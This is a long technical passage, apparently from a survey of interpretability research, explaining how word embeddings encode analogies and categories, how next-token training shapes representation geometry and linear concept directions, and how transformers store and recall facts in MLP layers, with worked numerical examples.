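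The model also explains a surprising result. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020 that the vector arithmetic for an analogy still works after every co-occurrence of its word pairs, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", is removed from the training data. If embeddings captured the relation from sentences that mention both words of a pair, the arithmetic should have failed.

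In the attribute model, those pairs contribute very little. With eight attributes, each of the 256 words has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting the pairs changes one of the 256 entries in each row of the table. The effect on the modes is at most on the order of √256 = 16, while the strengths of the attribute modes are on the order of 256. The gap widens with more attributes. Nearly all the information about the gender of "king" comes from how often it appears with the many other gendered words, such as "he" or "actress".

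Korchinski and colleagues made the same kind of deletion in the Wikipedia table, one category at a time, and accuracy hardly changed. The result is difficult to reconcile with the csPMI theorem as an account of real embeddings. The theorem depends on how often "king" and "queen" co-occur, and the deletion reduces that to zero, which makes their csPMI undefined. This doesn't disprove the theorem, which applies only to vectors that reproduce the table exactly. But real vectors can't do that, and the deletion suggests that their analogies come from a few strong modes spread over the whole vocabulary.

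The attribute model simplifies language a great deal. A word such as "bank" has several meanings with different attributes, some attributes apply only to words that have another attribute, and most words have no gender. To account for words without gender, the researchers added a neutral third value and found that the mode for the contrast between the other two values was almost unchanged.

Attributes can also be continuous, like the time of year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to such attributes in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. In these cases, the word vectors form curves and circles instead of parallelograms. When they deleted every sentence that mentions two months, the months kept their arrangement in embeddings of moderate size. They give broadly the same explanation, that many words besides the months also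 vary with the season.

These theories all concern models that learn from pairs of words. A transformer predicts from the whole preceding context, so it could in principle solve analogies in other ways. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that alignment between embeddings matters in transformers too. On its synthetic task, transformers first fitted the training facts, then learned to combine them, and only later solved analogies between categories. This last ability appeared after the embeddings of entities in different categories had aligned, much like those of the English and Italian relatives in Hinton's network. It also depended heavily on training settings such as weight decay, and larger models were not consistently better at it.

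## How next-token training arranges words by meaning, from 2019

word2vec picks up the strongest patterns in its word counts first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the same ordering for a network that predicts the properties of things. Their paper, which came out in a journal in 2019, tries to explain why children usually learn broad distinctions, such as animals and plants, before finer ones. Later work carried the idea over to next-token prediction, where the "properties" of a word are the contexts it can follow.

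### Broad categories first

The theory uses a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear function between them. The input is one active unit that identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output is a score for each property. The first matrix therefore works as an embedding matrix and the second as an unembedding matrix.

An example adapted from theirs is a table of four items and their properties. The canary, salmon, oak and rose all grow. The canary and salmon move, while the oak and rose have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. To find the modes of this table, we count the properties that each pair of items shares.

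| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which treats all four items alike, has the eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates animals from plants and has the eigenvalue 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0) separates canary from salmon and has the eigenvalue 3 − 2 = 1, as does (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates oak from rose. The singular values, which measure the strength of each mode in the original table, are the square roots of these eigenvalues: √7, √3, 1 and 1.

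Each mode needs a component in both weight matrices, and the update to one matrix is proportional to what the other already contains. A mode's strength therefore grows along the same S-shaped curve as in the word2vec theory. A mode with strength s in the data and a small starting strength ε is almost fully learned after time (τ/s)·log(s/ε), where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.001, this time is 3.0τ for the mode shared by all items, 4.3τ for the mode that separates animals from plants, and 6.9τ for each of the two modes that separate species.

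Between these times the network makes systematic mistakes. Here are its predictions for the canary once each mode is complete and before the next has grown:

| Property | Shared mode | + animal–plant | + canary–salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swims | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the network represents the canary as an average animal. Its embedding is the same as the salmon's, and the network predicts more strongly that the canary swims than it did before it learned anything about animals. Saxe and his co-authors connect such errors with false beliefs that children temporarily hold as they develop.

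The ordering depends on having two matrices. In a network with a single matrix from items to properties, every mode approaches its final strength at the same rate and is half learned after 0.69τ. A language model always has at least an embedding and an unembedding, so it resembles the two-matrix network in that respect. The derivation also requires small starting weights, nearly uncorrelated inputs and a squared-error loss, and the last two describe language modelling poorly.

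### The same order in a small transformer

Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, tested whether the ordering still appears in a transformer with the usual next-token loss. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to predict the last word of 92 sentences such as "robin can fly", built from eight living things, four relations and 36 possible endings. Many openings have several correct endings, so the loss can't reach zero.

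The model learned in two phases. It quickly learned which endings go with "can" or "has" regardless of the item, using only the embedding and output matrices. Then it slowly began to use the item as well, which required attention. To follow the second phase, Jones and McClelland decomposed the table of items and endings into modes and measured how much of each mode the model's predictions contained. Stronger modes appeared earlier and rose more steeply. The model distinguished plants from animals before it distinguished trees from flowers, and it distinguished oak from pine later still.

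The pine is the only plant in the data without leaves. During training, the model's probability for "leaves" after "pine has" first rose, then fell as the oak–pine mode began to grow. A mode is whatever varies together in the data, so it need not be a category. One mode captured an alternation between red and yellow across three pairs of items, which didn't fit the family tree.

The result extends the theory to cross-entropy loss and to a network with extra nonlinear steps, but it hardly tests the features specific to transformers. Attention stayed evenly divided between the two input words because there was only one item to attend to, and the MLP layer contributed nothing. The similarities among the eight learned embeddings correlated at 0.73, on average, with those among the same words in ten pretrained language models. But eight words give only 28 pairs, and most reasonable models of animals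 and plants would agree on many of them.

### Which words can follow which contexts

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue that a matrix takes the place of the property table when a model trains on text. The matrix has one row per vocabulary word and one column per distinct context in the training data. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

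The four organisms illustrate this too if the contexts are seven sentence openings, from "The organism that grows is the" to "The organism that has petals is the", and the vocabulary contains only the four names. The column for "moves" becomes ½ for canary and salmon and −½ for oak and rose, and the column for "flies" becomes ¾ for canary and −¼ for the others. The column for "grows" becomes all zeros because all four names can follow that opening, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The √7 mode disappears with it, leaving the animal–plant mode, at √3, as the strongest.

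The matrix ignores how often each word follows a context because the softmax function can't give a word probability 0 with a finite score. A word that never follows a context should have probability 0, so training keeps widening the gap between its score and the scores of words that do. The gap between two words that both follow the context should be finite. If one is nine times as common as the other, their scores should differ by log 9, or about 2.2. After long enough training, the finite gaps are tiny compared with the growing ones, which depend only on which words can follow the context.

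Since each score is a dot product, the word vectors (rows of the unembedding) and the context vectors (final hidden states) must together factorise the score matrix. Zhao, Thrampoulidis and others proved in 2024 that both sets of vectors converge in direction to the modes of this matrix, which the centred table closely approximates. A word's coordinates follow from the modes as in the word2vec theory, up to a rotation of the whole space. In the example, canary and salmon have a cosine similarity of −0.07, and canary and oak have one of −0.46. The two animals are closer because both can follow "The organism that moves is the".

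Most modes in real text are not as easy to interpret as one that separates animals from plants, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis look at combinations of modes. They take the strongest few and note whether a word has a positive or negative value in each. Words with the same pattern of signs form a group, and those with the largest values are its most typical members. In a small constructed dataset, one sign picked out animals, adding a second narrowed the group to mammals, and adding a third narrowed it to cats. In two collections of real text, each cut down to 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, they used five to seven modes and found groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. Contexts with the same signs as a group of words tended to fit those words, as "want to" and "like to" did with infinitive verbs.

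For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the full matrix would be too big to build, so the researchers decomposed the trained unembedding directly and again found groups that make sense to a reader. This is weak evidence because seven modes allow 128 sign patterns, and the researchers judged the groups by looking at word clouds.

The order of learning partly carries over to transformers. A two-layer transformer trained on the organism sentences could distinguish animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and finer groups between the 40th and the 200th. A proof that stronger modes come first exists only for squared error. With the loss that language models use, the modes affect each other as they grow, and nobody has solved the equations.

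Two other assumptions are less realistic. The theory treats every context vector as a free parameter that training can adjust independently, an abstraction known as the unconstrained features model. In a transformer, the vectors for "the old king" and "the old queen" come from the same weights, so they can't change independently. The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as there are words, while the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000.

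### When every context has one successor

Long contexts create a further difficulty because almost none occurs twice. A 500-word passage usually has only one next word in the training data. If this were true of every context, no two words would share a context, and the table of contexts and words would provide no basis for learning which words are similar.

Removing the openings about growing, moving and roots from the example leaves only "flies", "swims", "has bark" and "has petals", each with one possible successor. All the remaining modes then have strength 1, and every pair of words has the same cosine similarity, −⅓, so the canary is as far from the salmon as from the oak.

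Papyan and colleagues described this arrangement in 2020 in networks that classify images, and called it neural collapse. If a network trains on classes of equal size until its loss is close to zero, the final-layer vectors for all images in a class converge to a single vector, and the classes end up equally far apart. The vector for cars is then no closer to the one for trucks than to the one for dogs. Yet language models learn which words are alike, even though most contexts in their training data are followed by only one word.

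In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) looked for the missing similarity in small artificial languages. The first language has two colours and four shapes. Each of its 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The correct output is one of eight tokens, each representing a combination of colour and shape, such as RED_CIRCLE. Nothing in the output tokens marks RED_CIRCLE as related to RED_SQUARE, and the model never sees the general category "red" in its input.

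The researchers trained transformers of various sizes and compared the similarities among the final hidden states with two predictions. The first was that similarity would follow the number of attributes two inputs share, and the second was neural collapse, where inputs with the same output have high similarity and all others have none. After 30 passes through the data, the largest model's hidden states were arranged by shared attributes. After 10,000 passes, that structure had weakened and the model had moved towards collapse. This shift was clearest in the larger models. The early structure remained when the researchers left out pairs with the same output, so clustering by output doesn't fully explain it. The same structure also appeared and then weakened in two other languages that were closer to real sentences.

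The early structure probably comes from the input tokens. Each full context has one successor, but "dark red" and "light red" each appear before all four red outputs across the dataset. Their embeddings therefore receive similar updates, by the rule that governs the direct path in early training, and inputs that contain them start out with similar hidden states. The unconstrained features model omits this effect because it has no input tokens. Zhao and her co-authors propose a version that adds input similarity and reproduces the temporary phase.

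If the same holds for large models, they keep their semantic structure partly because training stops early. Collapse sets in when the loss approaches zero, and developers normally stop training while the loss is still far higher. In the experiments, collapse was generally strongest in the last layer, and similarity by attribute could remain visible in earlier layers, so the last layer seems to be the worst place to look for lasting structure.

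### From context distributions to distances

Another way to handle contexts that occur only once is to treat the training text as a sample from a wider distribution, in which every context has many possible next tokens. Wang (2026) takes this view in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* and asks how closely the distances between tokens' output vectors must follow the distances between the tokens' uses.

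For two tokens, let H be the Hellinger distance between the distributions of contexts in which they appear. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let D be the squared distance between the tokens' vectors, ε the model's average prediction error beyond what is unavoidable, and p the frequency of the rarer token. Wang proves that H lies between

√(1 − exp(−cD)) − √(ε/p) and √(1 − exp(−CD)) + √(ε/p)

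where c and C are constants that depend on the model. If prediction is perfect, the error terms vanish and tokens have the same vector only if they occur in the same contexts. The same bounds lead to a guarantee that a standard clustering method can recover groups of similar tokens from the vectors, with a limited share of mistakes.

Wang trained a small model to predict the next token in simulated text whose tokens belonged to 16 semantic groups. The training data did not include group labels. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distance between two groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the difference between their contexts. So training recovered much of the arrangement of the groups, though some pairs were out of order.

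The error term is too large for the theorem to cover most of a real vocabulary. Even if the model's excess loss ε is only 0.01, √(ε/p) is 1 for a token that makes up 1% of the text. That is the whole range of H, so the bounds rule nothing out. Nearly all tokens are rarer than that, which makes their error terms even larger. Rare words often have sensible vectors, but explaining them requires a different argument.

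### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that each high-level concept has its own direction, the same for every word, which is a stronger claim than similarity. Park and colleagues formally defined it in 2023. In the version used here, a binary concept such as male or female is linear if the difference between any two tokens that differ only in that concept points along one fixed direction. The steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" must therefore be parallel but can differ in length. A matching definition for hidden states uses pairs of contexts instead of pairs of tokens.

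Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive this property from next-token prediction. They assume that a list of yes-or-no concepts underlies every text. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The settled concepts determine the probabilities of the open ones, and a complete set of answers corresponds to exactly one token. The concepts may depend on each other. As in the unconstrained features model, each context and token has a freely adjustable vector.

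They give two reasons why directions should form. The first resembles GloVe's argument about ratios. In a softmax model, log(p(king)/p(queen)) equals f·(g_king − g_queen), where f is the hidden state and the g's are unembedding rows. Suppose the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then in all those contexts f has the same dot product with g_king − g_queen as with g_man − g_woman, so the two differences are equal in every direction those hidden states span. This condition often fails in real text, because words like "soldier" or "nurse" shift the odds without settling the gender.

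The second reason doesn't need equal odds. It comes from contexts that do settle the concept, where tokens with the wrong value should have probability 0. Let Δ be the difference between the female and the male token in some pair, f₁ the hidden state of a context that settles on female, and f₀ that of one that settles on male. The relevant part of the loss is approximately

exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

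Each gradient step adds a positive multiple of f₁ to Δ and subtracts a positive multiple of f₀. This holds for every pair of tokens, whatever their other attributes, so all the differences grow within the span of f₁ and f₀. The loss never reaches zero, so the growth never stops. Earlier work on this kind of loss shows that gradient descent converges to the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the cosine similarity between any two differences approaches 1. If the hidden states are trained at the same time, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal length, the difference between the hidden states aligns with that direction too.

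The alignment is slow. In the simplest case, with one fixed direction and one exponential term, the component of Δ along that direction grows as log(1 + t). If two differences start with length 1, at right angles to each other and to that direction, their cosine similarity is about 0.85 at time 10 and only 0.98 at time 1,000.

Their model also accounts for the observation that unrelated concepts have directions nearly at right angles. If learning that the next word is royal doesn't change the odds of its gender, then the change in the hidden state that adds "royal" must have a dot product of zero with the gender difference.

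In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. The researchers also tested Llama-2, Meta's language model from 2023. Differences between its unembedding rows aligned to some extent for the same concept and were almost perpendicular for different ones. The researchers then averaged the differences between the hidden states for the same passages in French and Spanish. This average was closer to the French–Spanish difference among tokens than to the differences for other concepts. The similarities in Llama-2 were well below those in the simulations, so "linear" describes a tendency in this model more than an exact rule.

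The strongest assumption is that every combination of concepts has exactly one token. This rules out synonyms and ambiguous words, and sixteen independent concepts would need 65,536 tokens. Jiang and colleagues found that the directions still formed when they left out some combinations or used fewer dimensions than concepts. This makes the assumption less of a concern, but the simulated data still contained only concepts of the assumed kind.

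The hypothesis has to be extended to cover categories within categories. Park and colleagues proposed that the vector for a narrow concept such as "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. Moving a hidden state from "bird" towards "fish" would then not change the probability of an animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. They used WordNet, a hand-built database that links "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal", to arrange words in a tree, and found that words co-occur less the more steps separate them. They also proved that if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in a regular tree, the strongest mode that divides the tree splits it at the root, and weaker modes split it further down.

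This is like the canary example, but with co-occurrence in place of shared properties. Nava and Wyart report that embeddings computed from word2vec's matrix have this pattern in many sampled trees, and that the unembedding rows of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google, also follow it closely. Approximate right angles can therefore arise from pairwise word statistics, even if the model doesn't need them to handle categories. The theory does not account for ambiguous words, which the researchers removed from the test, and it explains the average co-occurrence at each distance rather than the co-occurrence of individual pairs.

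### How two concepts line up

The argument from gradient descent implies perfect alignment, but trained networks rarely reach it. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) returned to the deep linear network to study how alignment changes during training and where it stops. They used two binary concepts, shape and colour, and measured alignment, α, as the cosine similarity between the step from circle to square among red objects and the same step among blue ones.

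Any difference between the two steps comes from an interaction, a part of the vector that belongs to a particular combination and that shape and colour can't explain separately. Let ν be the strength of the interaction mode divided by the strength of the shape mode. Then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), which is 1 without any interaction and 0 if the two modes are equally strong. For the end of training, Yang and colleagues derive

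α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the correct outputs. If both are 0.25, the network ends at 0.6. If either is zero, it ends at 1. The starting weights have no effect on the endpoint, but they do limit how high α can get along the way.

The formula also connects this theory with neural collapse. If every combination has its own output token, as in the language of colours and shapes, the interaction in the outputs is as strong as shape and ν_y is 1. If the inputs also have nothing in common, as is effectively the case in the unconstrained features model, ν_x is also 1 and α is 0, as collapse predicts. If the inputs share structure, ν_x is below 1 and some alignment remains at the end. A linear network has to keep this structure because, unlike a transformer, it can't create an interaction that its inputs lack. This may be why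 the semantic arrangement faded in the transformer but lasts in the linear network.

Alignment matters in practice because it affects how well linear probes generalize. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate squares from circles using only red objects, then applies it to blue ones. Under mild assumptions, its error rate depends on α and on how far apart the blue squares and circles are relative to their spread. If that separation gives an error rate of 2.3% at α = 1, the error rises to about 16% at α = 0.5 and to 50%, no better than guessing, at α = 0.

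Yang and colleagues get exact solutions by assuming squared error, symmetric data and an output matrix that is always optimal for the current hidden vectors. They relax some of these assumptions elsewhere in the paper. Greater depth improves alignment, but nonlinear functions weaken it, so the vectors are better aligned just before such a function than just after. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, also makes alignment depend more on the inputs and less on the outputs. Yang and colleagues report the same weakening in an image model and in Gemma 4, a recent open language model from Google. Probes in both models transferred better when the researchers removed the nonlinear step.

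## Facts stored in MLP layers, from 2020

Statistics of word use can explain why a model's vectors for "Paris" and "Lyon" end up close together, but not how the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Since 2020, researchers have looked for stored facts mainly in the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's layer parameters.

### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write an MLP layer's output for a hidden state x as a sum over its neurons, the units of the longer vector between its two matrices:

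MLP(x) = Σ_i f(k_i·x) v_i

The key k_i is the neuron's row in the first matrix, and the value v_i is its column in the second. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention. The dot product k_i·x measures how well the hidden state x matches the key. Applying the nonlinear function f to it gives the neuron's activation. If f is ReLU, negative dot products become zero. The layer multiplies v_i by the activation and adds the result to the hidden state. Ignoring later layers and the final rescaling, each unit of activation adds v_i·w_t to the score of token t, where w_t is the token's unembedding row.

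Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates. The first is 1 if the text mentions France, the second is 1 if the next word should be a capital city, and the third is 1 if the next word should be a currency. One neuron has the key (1, 1, −1) and a value that adds 1.5 to the score of "Paris". Another has the key (1, −1, 1) and a value that adds 1.5 to the score of "euro".

| Text so far | Hidden state | Activations | Added to "Paris" | Added to "euro" |
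|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | (1, 1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The currency of France is the | (1, 0, 1) | 0 and 2 | 0 | 3 |
| She moved to France | (1, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The capital of Japan is | (0, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Adding 3 to a token's score multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 20. When the text mentions France without a cue for a particular fact, both neurons respond and the layer adds both facts at half strength. Other neurons, such as one that detects Japan and promotes "Tokyo", would have to outweigh the mistake in the last row.

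Geva and her co-authors looked for such pairs in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the examples. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, more of them concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 10 responded to statements that something is part of a group, whatever the wording.

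The evidence on values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding and compared its top token with the word that actually followed the neuron's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and the match rate reached only 3.5% in the upper ones, though this is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Many of the clearest matches completed set phrases. For example, one neuron promotes "part" after "owing in large". Single neurons also usually did not determine a layer's output. A typical input activated hundreds of them, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from that of every individual neuron.

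### How training writes a pair

A key and its value develop together because the gradient for each contains the other. Take the last layer, whose output goes directly into the final hidden state. Let a_i be the activation of a neuron, w_y the unembedding row of the correct next token, and w̄ the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. With a step size η, one training step changes an active neuron by

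- η · a_i · (w_y − w̄) for the value;
- η · (v_i·(w_y − w̄)) · x for the key.

The value moves towards the correct token's row, and further if the neuron is more active. The key moves towards the current hidden state if the value favours the correct token, and away from it if the value favours the wrong ones. Inactive neurons don't change.

For a numerical example, let the hidden state have length 1 every time the fact appears, and let the vocabulary consist of "Paris", with the row (1, 0), and "Lyon", with (0, 1). A neuron starts with an activation of 0.5 and a value of (0.1, 0), and "Paris" is always correct. With η = 1, repetition gives:

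| Times seen | Activation | Value | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | (0.10, 0) | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.55 | (0.34, −0.24) | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 | (0.57, −0.47) | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.11 | (0.82, −0.72) | 0.85 |

The gains grow at first because a stronger value makes the key learn faster and vice versa, as with the modes of a two-matrix network. They shrink as the probability approaches 1. In real training, thousands of other texts activate the same neuron between two repetitions of a fact, so the fact needs either frequent repetition or neurons that few other texts activate.

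*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that the key-value form applies to any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each gradient step adds the product of an input and an error to the weight matrix, so the trained layer equals its starting weights plus one such product for each training example. We therefore learn little from the key-value form alone. Researchers need to test whether a particular fact depends on a particular part of the network.

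### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this with a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state.
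2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored hidden state carries information that the model uses to answer.

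The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring states just before the output also helped, as expected, but the effect at the subject was new. This effect came mainly from the MLP layers. Restoring only their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

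Meng and colleagues also restored a hidden state while keeping the later MLP layers at that token corrupted. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so their effect must pass through the MLP layers above them. The researchers concluded that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add facts about that subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

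### Editing a fact, and what an edit proves

Meng and colleagues then tried to change a stored fact by editing one MLP layer. They treated the layer's second matrix, W, as a single memory instead of looking at separate neurons. The key k is now the whole pattern of activations that the subject produces, and the value v is the layer's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", then replaced W with

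W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying this new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which activation patterns are common, and its inverse keeps the change small along directions that many other subjects use.

After the edit, the false answer became more probable than the true one in nearly all of 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. The model still preferred the true answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary training on the false statement. When an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but the field it gave for another physicist did not change.

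These successes do not prove that the edited layer had stored the original fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. The experiments showed no such relationship. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all edits, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

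This is partly because edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they used measures based on rephrased prompts or similar subjects, tried other editing methods, or tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Tracing matched editing success most closely in an artificial task that used the same noisy subjects as tracing, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

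They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can determine the answer, but not that it did so before the edit. The tracing result still stands because it comes from a different intervention, but it shows only where information about the subject is present and used during computation, not where the fact is stored.

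### Three steps of recall

Tracing finds important positions but doesn't show what each one contributes. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined these contributions in about 1,200 correct answers each from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The paper describes three steps in recalling a fact, illustrated here with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the".

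In the first step, the MLP layers enrich the subject. Attention brings information from "Miles" into the hidden state at "Davis", which then identifies the musician. The early MLP layers add vectors for several of his attributes, perhaps jazz, trumpet and albums. They can't add only the instrument, because attention can't bring in information from later tokens, and "plays" comes after "Davis". The two-neuron layer likewise had no information about later words when it processed "She moved to France".

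To measure enrichment, the researchers applied the unembedding to the hidden state at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, close to half of these also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the average of the subject's input embeddings in GPT-2 XL, the share was only about 4%. Turning off ten early MLP layers at that position reduced the share in a later layer by about 88%, while turning off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is crude, since a word in a passage about the subject isn't necessarily one of the subject's attributes, but turning off the MLP layers has a large effect on it.

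In the second step, information about the relation moves from "plays" to the final position, "the". In the third, attention heads at "the" read from the enriched subject vector at "Davis" and promote "trumpet". Geva and colleagues established the order by blocking attention from the final position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, while blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, at later layers.

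For 68.2% of the questions to GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention module at the final position. The answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's own vector, so attention doesn't simply copy the most prominent attribute. Attention may even supply part of the fact, because in 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer without any context. MLP layers at the final position also promoted the answer directly for 31.3% of the questions. The three steps describe the most common route, but these models don't store facts only in MLP layers.

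### The account in newer models

Those experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which date from 2019 and 2021. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated them on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the subject's last token again had a strong effect. In Alibaba's Qwen models, restoring early attention layers had a larger effect than restoring early MLP layers. A DeepSeek model gave the same result as the Qwen models, but it is a retrained Qwen model, so it isn't independent evidence.

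The Qwen result is hard to interpret. Holding the important attention layers in their corrupted condition barely reduced the effect of restoring a hidden state, which contradicts the first measurement. The researchers then switched off attention outputs completely, five layers at a time, and again found that attention contributed more than the MLP layers. But early attention at the last word of a name also combines the parts of the name, so removing it could prevent the model from identifying the subject, wherever the facts about that subject are stored. The four models in the main comparison also had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each test used only 100 facts.

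Rohweder and colleagues measured how much information about a subject is available from its vector before the model processes a relation. They used OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, and the neutral prompt "X is known for". They used other subjects of the same type to estimate how changes in a subject's hidden state affect the next token, then applied that estimate to each new subject. The correct answer was among the top five tokens for 71% of questions about which country a city is in, 42% of those about capitals, 12% of those about people's occupations and 1% of those about the names of people's fathers. Enrichment seems to cover some attributes much better than others, although a low figure can also mean that the model hasn't learned the answer.

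Token embeddings can also store facts. In the one-layer model from *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), the subject's embedding already holds the attributes, and the MLP only selects among them.

### Neurons for a relation

Even if facts depend on subject and relation together, a network could process each fact separately. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are specific to a relation, whatever the subject, in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied twelve relations in the two smaller Llama-2 models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters.

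For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", and four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over the whole prompt and measured how well this average separated the two groups. They kept the 3,000 neurons that separated the groups best, about 0.4% of those in the smaller model's MLP layers, as candidates for that relation. Most were in the middle layers.

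The researchers then set these neurons to zero and asked about 50 facts that had not been used to select them and involved different subjects. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, whereas disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The number of neurons that mattered varied by relation. Disabling 50 reduced accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, but the model still answered about 20% of the questions on people's occupations correctly with 50,000 disabled.

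The neurons also seem to compensate for one another. Across the twelve relations, 103 answers stayed correct with the top 1,000 neurons disabled but not with all 3,000 disabled. Disabling only the other 2,000 made just 25 of the 103 wrong. Facts that the models still recalled with all 3,000 disabled tended to be more common in a large public collection of training text, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

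Few of these neurons are specific to one relation. The candidates for "mother of" and "father of" shared 2,053 neurons, and disabling those for "father of" also made answers about mothers less accurate. Disabling the neurons for an athlete's sport reduced accuracy on the athlete's position, but not the other way round. Some effects are harder to explain. The neurons for constellations affected answers about which continent a landmark is on, and in the smaller model, disabling the neurons for any of five other relations improved accuracy on mothers.

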